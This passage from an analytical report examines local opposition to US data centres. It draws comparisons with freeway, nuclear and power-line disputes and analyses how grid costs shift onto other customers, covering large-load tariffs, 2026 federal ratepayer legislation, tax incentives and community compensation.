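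Sightline blamed the delay on shortages of power and grid equipment and on community opposition. The equipment shortage alone could account for much of it. A contractor told Construction Dive that electrical gear often takes 40 to more than 60 weeks to arrive, and a finished building cannot open without it.

The moratoria can hardly have caused the delays of 2026, because a data centre due to open that year needed its main local approvals by 2024 or 2025, when very few places had restrictions. Older forms of opposition, such as lawsuits and refused rezonings, may have contributed.

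Cancelled projects are also a small part of what developers plan. The 25 that Heatmap Pro counted in 2025 would have used about 4.7 gigawatts. That is nearly a third of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026, but the cancelled projects would have opened over several years. The 4.7 gigawatts is about 4 per cent of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF, a research company, expects American data centres to need by 2035.

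Developers keep proposing more data centres. The number of planned projects tracked by the data company Cleanview tripled between March and August 2026, according to Construction Dive. The number of operating data centres it tracked more than doubled. New building can't explain all of that increase in five months, which suggests that Cleanview was also finding sites it had missed. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* reported that the news of cancellations and moratoria was accurate but incomplete.

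Whether blocking a project reduces the country's total computing capacity depends on what is scarce. If transformers are scarce, the ones meant for a cancelled campus can go to another, and the country ends up with about the same computing capacity in a different place. If sites with spare grid capacity are scarce, losing one matters more, at least until a utility strengthens the grid somewhere else.

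Opposition can also make the grid shortage worse. After supervisors in Fairfax County, Virginia, approved a data centre that neighbours had fought for two years, the neighbours turned their opposition to the substation and transmission lines that the utility would have to build near their homes. When such a project opens late, a tracker might reasonably record the cause as either a power shortage or opposition.

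There is no good evidence so far that opposition has measurably slowed the growth of national computing capacity, but the restrictions are too recent to rule this out. Most of the projects they affected at an early stage would not have opened before 2027 or 2028, so it will not be possible to compare what developers finished with what they had planned until then.

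## What the earlier cases share with data-centre disputes, and where they differ

It will take several years to learn how much construction the American restrictions have stopped, but the outcomes of the older conflicts are known. The table gives short answers to the five opening questions for each older conflict and for three current disputes.

| Case | Who decides | Who loses a home | Can it move? | Chances to refuse | Cost of delay to the builder |
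|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban freeways | State engineers, later a federal secretary | Hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in cities | Only to another route | Almost none in 1956, several by 1973 | Low for states, since Washington paid 90 per cent |
| American reactors | Utility, federal licensers, state price-setters | Few people, if any | Only before construction | Several, mostly held by states | Very high once half built |
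| Three Gorges | Party leaders | More than a million people | No | One vote, after the party had decided | Bearable, with state revenue behind it |
| Digital Gateway, Virginia | Elected county board | Only owners who wanted to sell | Yes | Two board votes, then the courts | Low before construction |
| Southaven turbines, Mississippi | State regulator | Nobody | Yes, on trailers | None before the turbines arrived | High, because xAI wanted power at once |
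| Box Elder campus, Utah | State authority and county commissioners | Nobody | With difficulty | One county vote, then state permits and a water right | Low so far |

The number of homes lost does not reliably indicate whether opponents succeeded. Opponents of the Three Gorges Dam never stopped the work, even though it displaced more than a million people, while opponents of the Digital Gateway blocked a project that forced nobody out.

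The last two columns fit the outcomes better. Opponents did best where someone was free to refuse something the project needed, and where the builder would lose a lot by waiting or little by leaving. But a high cost of delay can help or hurt opponents. It pushed Shoreham's owner into a deal with the state, and it gave xAI a reason to run turbines before anyone could object. Six cases are also too few to establish a rule.

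### Distant benefits, late news and borrowed tactics

In all of these disputes, the people near the project live with harms that most of its users never notice. Zweifel-Keegan calls this the "sacrificial lamb problem" in *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association. He takes the idea from *Powerline*, a book by Barry Casper and Paul Wellstone about Minnesota farmers who fought a high-voltage line across their land. The description fits data centres less well than freeways, because a data centre pays local taxes. The dispute is therefore often within the county, between the council that collects the taxes and the residents who live close enough to hear the fans.

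Residents also tend to find out late. The Yellow Book mapped freeways through cities before anyone there had a hearing, and officials in Hermantown, Minnesota, knew about a data centre for a year before the public did. Complaints about this are common online. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, collected 798 Reddit posts and more than 100,000 comments on data centres, used a language model to sort the posts by stance, and grouped the arguments against. Water, power and other resources made up 42.8 per cent of the opposing arguments, and contested siting and secrecy 34.2 per cent. These shares come from one website and may not match what neighbours think. The sorting rules also counted any post reporting a data centre's rejection as opposition, whatever the poster believed.

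Opponents of nuclear plants and data centres have both copied tactics from earlier protests. Seabrook's protesters borrowed the site occupation from Wyhl, but theirs failed. According to Zweifel-Keegan, data-centre opponents usually start a Facebook group, fill the zoning hearing and demand a moratorium, then turn to lawsuits, recalls or ballot measures if the council won't act. The Stop Data Centers Coalition reports more than 500 member organisations. A moratorium is easier to copy than an occupation, since the next county can adopt a similar text in one evening.

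This may partly explain why opposition has grown so fast. Zweifel-Keegan cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 61 per cent of American adults opposed data centres in their area, up from 49 per cent in the spring.

### What a council can refuse, and what no site can fix

Freeways took people's homes, a loss that courts and housing officials could count. From 1968, a state had to show that replacement housing existed for the families it displaced, and Massachusetts couldn't do this in Boston. People who live near data centres keep their houses, so they can't rely on that rule. They have to argue that a data centre will cause noise, harm their wells or lower their property values, which is harder to prove before construction.

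Opponents of data centres have a local vote early in the process, which the freeway families lacked. City councils could not stop an Interstate in 1956, but a data centre that needs rezoning must first get the council's approval. Local bodies sometimes refuse even when a developer says no rezoning is necessary. In Upper Merion, Pennsylvania, a developer argued that plans for five data centres already complied with the code. Roughly 18,000 people signed a petition against them, and the supervisors rejected the plans in August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The 1960s blueprint for fighting against data centers*. The developer has promised to appeal and may well win, since a board has a weak case for refusing a plan that complies with the code.

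Another local refusal looks a lot like Suffolk County's at Shoreham. In April 2026 the utilities authority in Ypsilanti, Michigan, stopped providing new water and sewer services to data centres for a year. Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*, notes that this blocks a project of the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. The authority could do this without ruling on the project itself, because the project needed those services.

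Some people object to AI itself, so moving a data centre to another site would not resolve their objection. Mural links the local fights to wider unease about AI-generated "slop", a possible financial bubble and the role of technology in general. Spotlight PA (2026) describes the activism as one of the few counterweights to AI's rise. *The Data Center Rebellion*, published on the activist site ZNetwork, cites a June poll in which 63 per cent of voters supported pausing construction of all AI data centres for at least a year.

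It is hard to say how many opponents of data centres object to AI itself, since a voter may want a national pause because of electricity bills. None of the four groups of arguments that Koyama and colleagues found is mainly about AI, although the 13 per cent they label political could include such objections. The anti-nuclear movement is the best parallel among the older cases, because many of its members wanted no reactors anywhere, so moving a plant down the coast would not have satisfied them.

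### Whether mobility helps the opponents

A company that can go elsewhere has less reason to fight. In 1960 Stanford University and the city of Palo Alto, California, announced that the electronics firm Ampex would build a campus in the university's industrial park. The council had already rezoned the land. The university's president received nearly 400 letters of protest within four months, and residents collected 2,000 signatures, twice what they needed, to force a referendum, which they narrowly lost. Ampex still built elsewhere because the year of campaigning had deterred it, as the historian Jason Heppler recounts in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

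A highway department that had won the vote would have started digging, but a data-centre company may still leave because moving costs it less. Suppose another site would cost a company $30 million more, and each month of dispute costs it $4 million. Eight months of delay would cost $32 million, so opponents who can credibly threaten that much delay make leaving the cheaper choice. Seabrook's owner could leave only by abandoning a half-built reactor, so the same threat would have achieved much less.

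Refusing a data centre can also cost a town little. Massachusetts risked hundreds of millions of dollars in federal money when it gave up its freeways, whereas a town that turns away a data centre forgoes taxes it has never collected. A prosperous suburb can bear that loss more easily than a county that can't pay for its schools. Companies know that a poor county may see the offer as its only chance.

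Because a data centre can be built elsewhere, opponents can more easily keep it out of one place but have a harder time preventing it from being built at all. How much harder depends on how many places refuse. If each refusal delays a developer by six months and the developer tries one site at a time, the average delay is one month when one place in seven refuses, six months when half refuse, and four and a half years when nine in ten refuse. Real developers pursue several sites at once, which shortens the delay, but good sites are scarce, which lengthens it. Either way, as refusals spread, they would have little effect on national building for a long time and then quite suddenly a large one.

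They would also push projects towards the communities least able to object. In *AI Data Center Opposition*, the environmental scholar Gottlieb describes a 1984 consultants' report that recommended placing waste facilities in vulnerable low-income communities. He also lists a Capital B article from January 2026 titled "After a White Town Rejected a Data Center, Developers Targeted a Black Area". One article doesn't show a national pattern, though freeway routes also shifted towards communities less able to object.

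A data-centre project becomes harder to move as it advances. A campus that depends on a particular gas pipeline has few alternative sites, and once the servers are running the company will fight to stay.

### Maryland's Piedmont power line

Data centres can move more freely than the power lines that feed them. The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project, a planned 500,000-volt line, resembles the highway cases more closely than any data centre does. It would run 67 miles through Baltimore, Carroll and Frederick counties. PJM, the regional grid operator, asked for proposals in February 2023 because rising demand and closing power plants threatened to overload the grid. In April 2024 it signed an agreement with PSEG Renewable Transmission, a New Jersey company, to have the line working by June 2027.

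Joanne Frederick, who owns 100 acres in northern Baltimore County, learned of the planned power line that July from a neighbour's text message (Scotten, 2025, *As AI drives up electricity demand, rural residents get caught*). Another landowner, Betsy McFarland, told Scotten the companies "want to use Maryland as an extension cord". Much of the demand comes from northern Virginia, where Maryland farmers have no vote. PJM replies that Maryland needs the line to keep its own power supply reliable.

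PSEG chose a 150-foot-wide strip for its power line, saying it had fewer homes and conservation easements nearby than the alternatives, the Baltimore television station WMAR reported. Highway engineers in the 1950s, by contrast, often built through crowded districts. But the three counties have no more power over the line than cities had over the Interstates. Frederick County Government's *Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project* lists 131 farm-zoned parcels in the line's path. The county opposes the line but acknowledges that it has no legal say. The state's Public Service Commission decides. If it grants a certificate, PSEG can use eminent domain, most likely to take easements, which are rights to use a strip that the farmer still owns.

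The landowners' main tactic has been to keep surveyors out, which worked for a while because of a gap in Maryland law. The state would not treat PSEG's application as complete without field studies, and PSEG could not do them without entering private land. The law gives a right of entry to companies "having the power of eminent domain", but the owners argued that PSEG would get that power only with the certificate it was applying for.

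PSEG sued hundreds of landowners, and in June 2025 a federal judge ordered them to let its surveyors in. On 6 August 2026 an appeals court upheld the order against 117 of the owners. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces as *PSEG Renewable Transmission LLC v. Arentz Family, LP*, the judges reasoned that legislators could not have meant to create a certificate nobody could obtain. PSEG therefore probably had the power to conduct surveys, but not to take land until the state approved the line. A property-law blog post, *CA4 Puts the Cart Before the Horse* (2026), objects that the court let a private company in based on a power it did not yet have. The owners had also suggested that the state could do the surveys itself, but the judges answered that the law allows this without requiring it.

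Some owners kept resisting. In July the trial judge held one in contempt for obstructing and threatening surveyors, ordered her to pay $2,000, and let US marshals accompany the surveyors onto a handful of properties (Condon, *Surveys for Piedmont power line can continue, appellate court rules* (2026)). On 4 November dozens of owners asked the Supreme Court to take the case (WCBM, *Baltimore County landowner's family legacy caught in power line court fight* (2026)). A win there would affect only the surveys.

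The line will miss its deadline. The Maryland Public Service Commission's *PSC Sets Schedule for MPRP Case* records that PSEG wanted a decision by 31 March 2026. The commission's *Order on Revised Procedural Schedule* (2026) sets hearings for 11 to 21 May 2027 and a target date for a final order 60 days later, about 20 July. That is seven weeks after the line was supposed to be carrying electricity. In November 2025 the three counties and the Maryland Farm Bureau asked the commission to dismiss the case for this reason, but the case is still open.

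The refusals explain less of the delay than they seem to. The state's reviewers estimate that an application takes about 30 months to assess, and PSEG filed in December 2024, so a review of that length would end in mid-2027. PSEG's own timetable was never realistic. A better measure of the refusals' effect is the schedule change in August, when the commission moved the last written arguments from mid-February to late June after the reviewers complained of missing data. Four months is a modest delay for a fight involving hundreds of families, though the surveys may still find something that changes the route.

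The courts made the government justify a road in the Overton Park case, but in Maryland they have so far helped the builder of a power line. Even if the commission refuses the line, its decision might not be final. Law360's *High Court Won't Let Pa. AG Enter Grid Project Suit* reported that in June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to let Pennsylvania's attorney general join a case that had allowed another power line to proceed after state regulators rejected it.

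### Pipelines, railroads and other comparisons

Jane Kleeb led the fight in Nebraska against the Keystone XL oil pipeline and now works against data centres. In Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics*, she says that in both fights developers leave residents feeling unheard and the industry blames a few unnamed "bad actors". She also says opposition to data centres is forming faster than her pipeline coalitions, which took years to build.

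Kevin Book, an energy analyst at ClearView Energy Partners, draws the more useful lesson that most fossil-fuel development continued after Keystone XL was cancelled, and that states worried about fracking mostly tightened the rules or raised taxes. The freeway revolts likewise stopped some well-known stretches of road but left most of the system intact. Book also advises companies to win acceptance by listening and helping people "process emotions". That might reduce opposition, but it would not reduce the exhaust from a turbine. Legally, a pipeline is closer to the Piedmont line than to a data centre, because it needs a continuous strip of other people's land.

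Zweifel-Keegan draws a comparison with the railroads from the historian Richard White's *Railroaded*. White argues that the transcontinental companies built far ahead of demand with political favours and risky debt, and that many of them later failed. The comparison is a warning about investors, but it is little help in understanding local opposition. Zweifel-Keegan points out that most citizens welcomed the railroads, and that the people who resisted, Native Americans, faced violence and removal on a scale far beyond anything in today's disputes.

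Zweifel-Keegan's power-line example is a closer precedent. When the Minnesota farmers lost faith in the official process, some blocked construction with machinery and piles of manure. Others, calling themselves "bolt weevils", shot out thousands of glass insulators or toppled towers until the state sent in troopers. The farmers delayed the line for years. He sees no sign of sabotage against data centres so far.

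Comparisons with Walmart stores and rural energy projects help to explain the timing of the opposition. Michael Hicks, an economist at Ball State University, told Commercial Observer that nobody minded the first Walmart and that resistance grew as more arrived. The energy writer Bryce (2026) likens the backlash to rural campaigns against wind and solar farms. If he is right, much of the anger is about large industrial projects on farmland and would exist without AI.

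### The charge of self-interest

Supporters of data centres often dismiss the opposition as "not in my backyard" (NIMBY) sentiment. *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, blames a mixture of NIMBYism and a general fear of technology. It argues that data centres cause little noise, pollution or traffic and use about as much water as an office building, and that there is little evidence they have raised electricity prices nationally. It presents the Box Elder campus as a model of how little a data centre can affect its neighbours, because the campus would generate its own power.

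The example is poor because a 7.5-gigawatt gas plant would affect the neighbourhood more than anything else in the plan. But the general point has some merit, since many data centres run for years without complaint and residents facing a first proposal may imagine the worst.

Gottlieb replies that companies have used the NIMBY label since the fights over toxic waste in the 1970s, and that campaigners answered it with the slogan "Not in Anybody's Yard". He says freeway opponents argued about routes, but also about what a car-based system did to transit and walkable streets. Data-centre opponents likewise object to secret deals, energy use and water use, which would be problems at any site. He concedes that the NIMBY charge is stronger when wealthier residents oppose affordable housing.

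Both descriptions fit some people. One test is whether an opponent would be content to see the project built in the next county. Some would. Frederick, for instance, says she is not campaigning against data centres themselves. According to Reason's essay, people accept that housing has to go somewhere but do not accept this about data centres. That is true of some opponents, and it undercuts the NIMBY charge against them, because they don't want data centres in anyone's backyard.

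Motives matter less than either side suggests. A noise measurement is accurate or inaccurate regardless of who asks for it, and landowners who sell and councils that want the tax revenue are self-interested too. Self-interest becomes a real problem when refusing a project moves its harm to people with less power to refuse.

### What carries over from each precedent

Judging by the freeway revolts, scattered local fights can change national law, and a blocked project may reappear in a neighbourhood less able to resist it. Massachusetts could give up a road and ask Congress for transit money, but there is no public fund for data centres that a town could redirect. Private developers also cannot wait for decades, as state highway departments could.

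In the nuclear disputes, control over something the plant needed, such as an evacuation plan or a price increase, mattered more than the size of the protests. Ypsilanti's refusal of water suggests that this kind of control works against data centres too. The dates do not support activists' usual claim that protest ended reactor building. The market is also the opposite of the one reactors faced, since data-centre developers keep announcing new sites.

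Three Gorges shows that people can be severely harmed by a project without gaining any power over it, and that officials can withdraw a promise nobody can enforce. It doesn't show that a determined government can always build, because an American developer usually needs a local council's consent, which the dam's builders did not. The precedent becomes more relevant where a state takes away the local vote.

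All of these inferences share a weakness because people remember dramatic cases. Overton Park, Seabrook and Keystone XL are famous because something unusual happened there, while historians have largely ignored the thousands of miles of highway that nobody contested. The freeway and reactor evidence is stronger than the rest because researchers also examined whole populations, such as every reactor that utilities cancelled over a decade. The work on Three Gorges includes no comparable count of Chinese dams, so researchers could easily miss an ordinary project that a ministry halted.

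Studies of data centres often make the same mistake of looking only at cancelled projects. Carbon Direct drew lessons from cancellations in places such as Buckeye, Arizona, and Monroe County, Georgia. If half of all projects faced protests and protest made no difference, half of the cancelled projects would still have faced protests, and each of those would look like a win for the protesters. A fairer test would follow every large project announced in a given year, including those that got no press coverage. Miklian's inventory comes closest, but most of its projects are too recent to have a known outcome.

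## Who pays and who benefits: electricity charges, taxes and compensation

A data centre's noise and exhaust stop within a few miles, but its effect on electricity bills can reach several states. A household in western Maryland may pay more for electricity because of a campus in Virginia and get none of the tax revenue. Politicians of both parties blame rising bills for part of the backlash. In polling reported in Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), 71 per cent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42 per cent a year earlier.

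### How the cost reaches other customers

Data centres can raise other customers' electricity bills because a large campus often needs its own substation and stronger transmission lines, and utilities normally spread grid costs over everyone who uses the grid. Rogers and colleagues warn that without clear rules, households and small businesses may pay for equipment that mainly serves one company. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted $4.3 billion of such connections charged to all customers in 2024 in seven states served by PJM, the eastern grid operator. Water bills can also rise if a town has to enlarge its waterworks years earlier than planned.

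A utility that owns power stations may also build a new one to meet expected demand and recover the cost through its rates over several decades. If the demand doesn't arrive, the remaining customers still pay, as they did for many of the reactors that utilities cancelled in the 1970s and 1980s.

The third route, capacity prices, affects people who live nowhere near the new lines. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year. Every plant in an area gets the same price, so extra demand raises payments to existing plants as well as new ones. PJM buys roughly 135,000 megawatts, so each extra $100 per megawatt-day costs customers about $4.9 billion a year. The price rose from about $29 for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 for the next year. A temporary cap then held it to about $330 in each of the following two auctions.

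Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM's market, recalculated the auctions without data centres' demand. It estimated that data centres accounted for $23.1 billion, or 49 per cent of the total cost, over the three auctions held between July 2024 and December 2025. This is the best estimate available for any American region, but it includes forecast demand from data centres, some of which may never be built. PJM also changed how it rates the reliability of power plants during this period, which raised prices. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group critical of the build-out, estimated that the first of these auctions raised household bills by about $16 a month in Ohio and $18 in western Maryland.

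National evidence points the other way. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have lower prices after inflation. A grid with spare capacity can sell more power without building much, which spreads its fixed costs over more sales. The two findings are compatible because the national study covers years when many grids had spare capacity, while PJM's auctions cover a period when its grid was running short of it. Libertarian critics of the backlash are therefore right that data centres have not clearly raised prices nationally, but that does not help PJM's customers.

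Forecasters assume that spare capacity will run out in more places. A 2025 study from Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities projected that data centres and cryptocurrency mining would raise the average cost of generating electricity in the United States by 8 per cent by 2030, and by more than 25 per cent in central and northern Virginia. Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found in December 2024 that data centres were paying their full share at the time. But it estimated that a typical household served by Dominion Energy could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, before inflation, because of new power plants and lines.

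### AEP Ohio's large-load tariff

A large-load tariff is a set of electricity terms for very large customers, meant to keep other customers from paying the costs of serving them. AEP Ohio, the utility for the Columbus area, stopped accepting new data centres in 2023 because requests for power far exceeded what its lines could carry. In July 2025 the state's utility commission approved a large-load tariff that let it resume.

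The tariff covers new data centres larger than 25 megawatts. Each must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity it signs up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years, including up to four years to build up to full demand. It must also show that it can afford the commitment, and pay an exit fee if it cancels. Large technology companies opposed the terms, arguing that they singled out data centres when other industries also use a lot of power.

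Requests to AEP Ohio for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Developers had been able to ask for power at several possible sites at little cost, so part of the demand the utility was planning for had probably never been real. Customers would have paid for lines to serve it.

### Built for 500 megawatts, used for 200

Suppose a data-centre company tells its utility that it will need 500 megawatts. The utility builds lines and substations that cost $60 million a year to pay off and maintain, and charges the company $120,000 a year for each megawatt it uses. At 500 megawatts, the charge would cover the whole cost. But the company uses only 200, perhaps because it has moved some of its servers to another state.

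| Capacity the company uses | Without a minimum charge | With an 85 per cent minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 500 megawatts | Company $60m, others nothing | Company $60m, others nothing |
| 200 megawatts | Company $24m, others $36m | Company $51m, others $9m |
| None | Company nothing, others $60m | Company $51m, others $9m |

If the system's only other customers are a million households, the shortfall at 200 megawatts costs each household $3 a month without the minimum charge and 75 cents with it. Over eight years at that level, the households would pay $288 million without the minimum and $72 million with it. The utility could close the remaining gap by charging about $141,000 a megawatt, so that charges on 85 per cent of the capacity cover the full cost of the equipment.

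Minimum charges still leave other customers exposed to two costs. Transmission lines last 40 years or more, so if a company leaves when its 12-year contract ends, the remaining customers may have to pay much of the cost. AEP Ohio's tariff also covers only its wires. The utility doesn't own the power plants, so the tariff cannot undo a rise in PJM's capacity price, the source of the largest measured cost to other customers.

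### The Ratepayer Protection Act

In 2026 Congress tried to turn this idea into a national standard. The Ratepayer Protection Act would have amended the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, a 1978 law that requires state regulators to consider certain standards but not to adopt them. Under the proposed standard, large customers would pay the full extra cost of the power plants, transmission and local lines built for them, and give financial guarantees, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*. The standard first applied to any non-residential customer of 100 megawatts or more. In July the committee narrowed it to data centres, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes*.

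The House passed the bill by 417 votes to 3 in mid-September. States would have had one year to start considering the standard and two to finish, and could then have rejected it. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" a change already under way as more states adopted large-load tariffs (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

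The bill stalled twice in the Senate. On 17 September Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican in a close re-election race, asked the Senate to pass it without a vote, which any one senator can block. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected because the standard was voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). Husted warned that if people expected every data centre to raise their bills, "communities will reject plans". On 30 September a motion to take up the bill got 57 votes, three short of the 60 it needed, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Four Democrats voted for the motion. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless" and wanted data centres to cover their costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim".

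Heinrich's alternative, the GRID Savings Act, was mandatory, but according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge*, it covered only transmission, while the House bill also covered power plants and local lines. The act also relied on the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, whose authority over large customers is disputed. Neither bill would have forced data centres to pay for everything built for them.

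Other critics wanted much more. Food & Water Watch, which supports a federal moratorium, said of the House bill that "this is not it", according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*. Heinrich said in E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan* that he opposed a moratorium because it would push data centres into places with the lowest standards, "probably" the communities least able to resist. Freeway routes shifted after the revolts, which lends his worry some support, though a nationwide moratorium would leave developers nowhere else in the United States to go.

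Republicans said that Democrats were denying them a win before the November elections. That may have been part of the motive, but Democratic votes after the elections were consistent with the party's stated objection. On 19 November the Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which includes a mandatory rule, by 62 votes to 33, with Schumer and 14 other Democrats in favour (Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The House also passed it, and President Trump signed it on 3 December.

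The act mainly aims to speed up permits for energy and transport projects. The version the Senate passed directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. States can use the money to lower other customers' rates, and utilities must report separately what they sell to data centres. Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, expects data centres to contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under the old policy. The increase averages $3.5 billion a year nationwide. The monitor's estimate for capacity in PJM alone works out at more than twice that, so many bills could stay high even if the act succeeds on transmission.

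Environmental groups opposed the act for other reasons. The Sierra Club objected to its limits on court review and its changes to environmental law, and Lavelle (2026), in *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight*, reported fears that it would accelerate the boom. Heatmap News disagreed both with supporters who said the act does nothing for data centres and with opponents who called it a gift to the industry. The act makes pipelines and transmission lines easier to build, and data centres need both. Trump promised that it would set off the biggest wave of infrastructure investment since the country built its interstate highways, according to Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*. The act may therefore reduce one of the harms that opponents object to, while weakening the lawsuits they use against the others.

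### What company pledges are worth

The White House has a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which companies promise to keep the cost of their power from being passed on to other customers. More than 300 utilities, electric cooperatives, technology companies and others have signed. Microsoft separately promised in January 2026 to ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving it, and not to seek cuts in local property taxes.

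The White House pledge is voluntary, and a household whose bill goes up can't sue a company for breaking it. A promise becomes binding when a utility writes it into a tariff or a power contract and the state commission approves it. In December 2025, Michigan's commission approved a 19-year contract for the Saline Township campus with an 80 per cent minimum charge.

Signing may still make a difference, since a company that has publicly promised to pay its way will find it awkward to fight a tariff that requires it to. But it is hard for a company to know whether it has kept the promise, because although its engineers can add up the cost of a substation, the company's effect on a capacity auction depends on what every other customer does.

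### Ireland's connection rules

Data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 per cent in 2015. By then the grid operator had largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, the national regulator, replaced the pause with conditions for new connections.

A new data centre must now provide power plants or batteries, on its site or nearby, that can match the full demand it asks the grid to supply. These plants and batteries must take part in the wholesale market, so they can supply other users when electricity is short. Within six years of connecting, the data centre must also meet at least 80 per cent of its annual demand with electricity from new renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland. Network operators consider whether the local grid is already congested, and data centres must report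 their energy use and emissions each year.

These rules deal with the shortage itself, while AEP Ohio's tariff mainly deals with the bill for wires. A data centre that brings as much capacity as it uses has much less effect on the price others pay for capacity. The drawback is that the easiest plant to build on a site is often gas-fired, and environmental groups criticised the Irish rules for this reason. Neighbours may get turbines like those at Southaven, though Irish plants still need planning and emissions approvals. Under the six-year allowance, a data centre could run mostly on fossil fuels at first.

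### Tax breaks and jobs

A data centre often affects state and local budgets very differently. Virginia exempts data centres' servers and other equipment from sales tax, which cost the state $928 million in the 2023 financial year, according to JLARC. Counties still collect property tax on the buildings and equipment. In Loudoun County, which has more data centres than anywhere else, data centres provided about 31 per cent of local revenue. Taxpayers in counties with no data centres help to pay for the exemption and get little back.

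JLARC estimated that the state recovered 48 cents in revenue for each dollar it gave up. That is a better return than many of Virginia's other incentives produce, and it leaves out the wages that people earned. In 2019 JLARC had estimated that 90 per cent of the investment by exempt companies would not have come to Virginia without the tax break. If so, the exemption mostly attracted data centres that would otherwise have gone to another state. Now that 36 states offer incentives, each has to give up revenue partly to match the others.

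Most data centre jobs come during construction. JLARC found that a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet employs about 1,500 workers at the peak of building and about 50 afterwards, roughly half of them contractors. At that ratio, the 22 million square feet planned for Virginia's Digital Gateway would have employed about 4,400 people. QTS's promise of thousands of jobs was therefore plausible, but the campus would have covered 1,760 acres, which works out to about two and a half jobs per acre. Rogers and colleagues note that the permanent jobs tend to be skilled and well paid. These jobs may not go to the people who live next to the site.

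Property tax is a county's stronger reason to accept a data centre, but the revenue falls quickly unless the company keeps replacing its servers, as Michigan's tables for valuing such equipment show. A county that bases permanent spending on the first year's revenue could be short of money a few years later.

### What Saline Township got

The Michigan township's agreement with the developer, Related Digital, is a useful example of a benefits deal because a court can enforce it. The township board refused to rezone the farmland in September 2025. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a type of land use, and the board settled within weeks.

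Related Digital agreed to pay about $14 million, most of it to local fire departments and the rest to a community fund and farmland preservation. It also agreed to limit noise, build on only part of its 575 acres, and use a closed cooling system that reuses its water. These limits probably matter more to the neighbours than the money, which is about 0.2 per cent of the campus's announced cost of $7 billion.

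Most benefits agreements are private contracts, so a town has to sue if the developer breaks its promise. Saline's is a consent judgment, so the township can go straight back to the court that entered it. But residents are not parties to the judgment, so if the fans are too loud, they depend on the township board to act, and the board settled partly because it could not afford a long lawsuit. The threat of that lawsuit also weakened the township in the negotiations. A council that can still refuse a project has much more bargaining power.

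### When money lowers support

In 1993 the Swiss government was considering the village of Wolfenschiessen, in central Switzerland, as a site for low- and medium-level nuclear waste. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents, and about 51 per cent said they would accept the facility. When interviewers asked the same people again, adding that parliament had decided to pay every resident, support fell to about 25 per cent.

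The offers were large, at $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 a year per person for as long as the facility operated. The amount made no noticeable difference. Interviewers raised the offer for everyone who refused, and only one person changed their mind, so it seems unlikely that many were holding out for a better price.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, who published the results in 1997 as *The Cost of Price Incentives*, argue that many residents had agreed out of civic duty, since the country had to put its waste somewhere. In their view, the offer of payment led people to treat the decision as a sale instead, which economists call motivational crowding out. Some may also have felt that accepting the money would look like taking a bribe. The survey found little sign that the generous offer made people think the site was more dangerous.

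One weakness of the design is that everyone heard the question without money first, so some may have changed their answer because the interviewer seemed to be pressing them. Asking one group with the payment and another without it would have avoided this. The answers were also hypothetical. When Wolfenschiessen voted in 1994, with compensation for the community on offer, a majority accepted the site, but the voters of the wider canton, Nidwalden, blocked it the next year.

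Later research has found that payment can help, depending on the facility and how people receive it. In *Reversing Nuclear Opposition* (2011), Hank Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that Americans were more willing to accept a nuclear waste site if it came with a research laboratory, which looks less like a bribe than cash does. Payments to towns that host landfills are routine in the United States. Robin Jenkins, Kelly Maguire and Cynthia Morgan studied 104 large private landfills in 2004 and found that host communities got more when residents took part in the negotiations.

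Payment might work better for data centres than it did for the waste site in the Swiss survey. Few people feel a duty to host a private company's servers, so there is less goodwill for money to crowd out. Nobody has yet run a comparable test for data centres. The cases so far are discouraging for developers, since the project in Matthews, North Carolina, failed even though its taxes would have equalled half the city's budget. However, taxes paid to a city are weak compensation for the people living beside the site.

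Who receives the money may therefore matter as much as the amount. Payments for a data centre usually go to a council or a public fund, and officials decide how to spend them, as they did with much of the compensation for the Three Gorges Dam. A developer could instead guarantee the sale price of the nearest homes, or pay to replace any well that runs dry. These promises would cost the developer little if the site is as quiet and harmless as it said, but a lot if it isn't.

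## Who decides, and when: notice, state siting powers and volunteer sites

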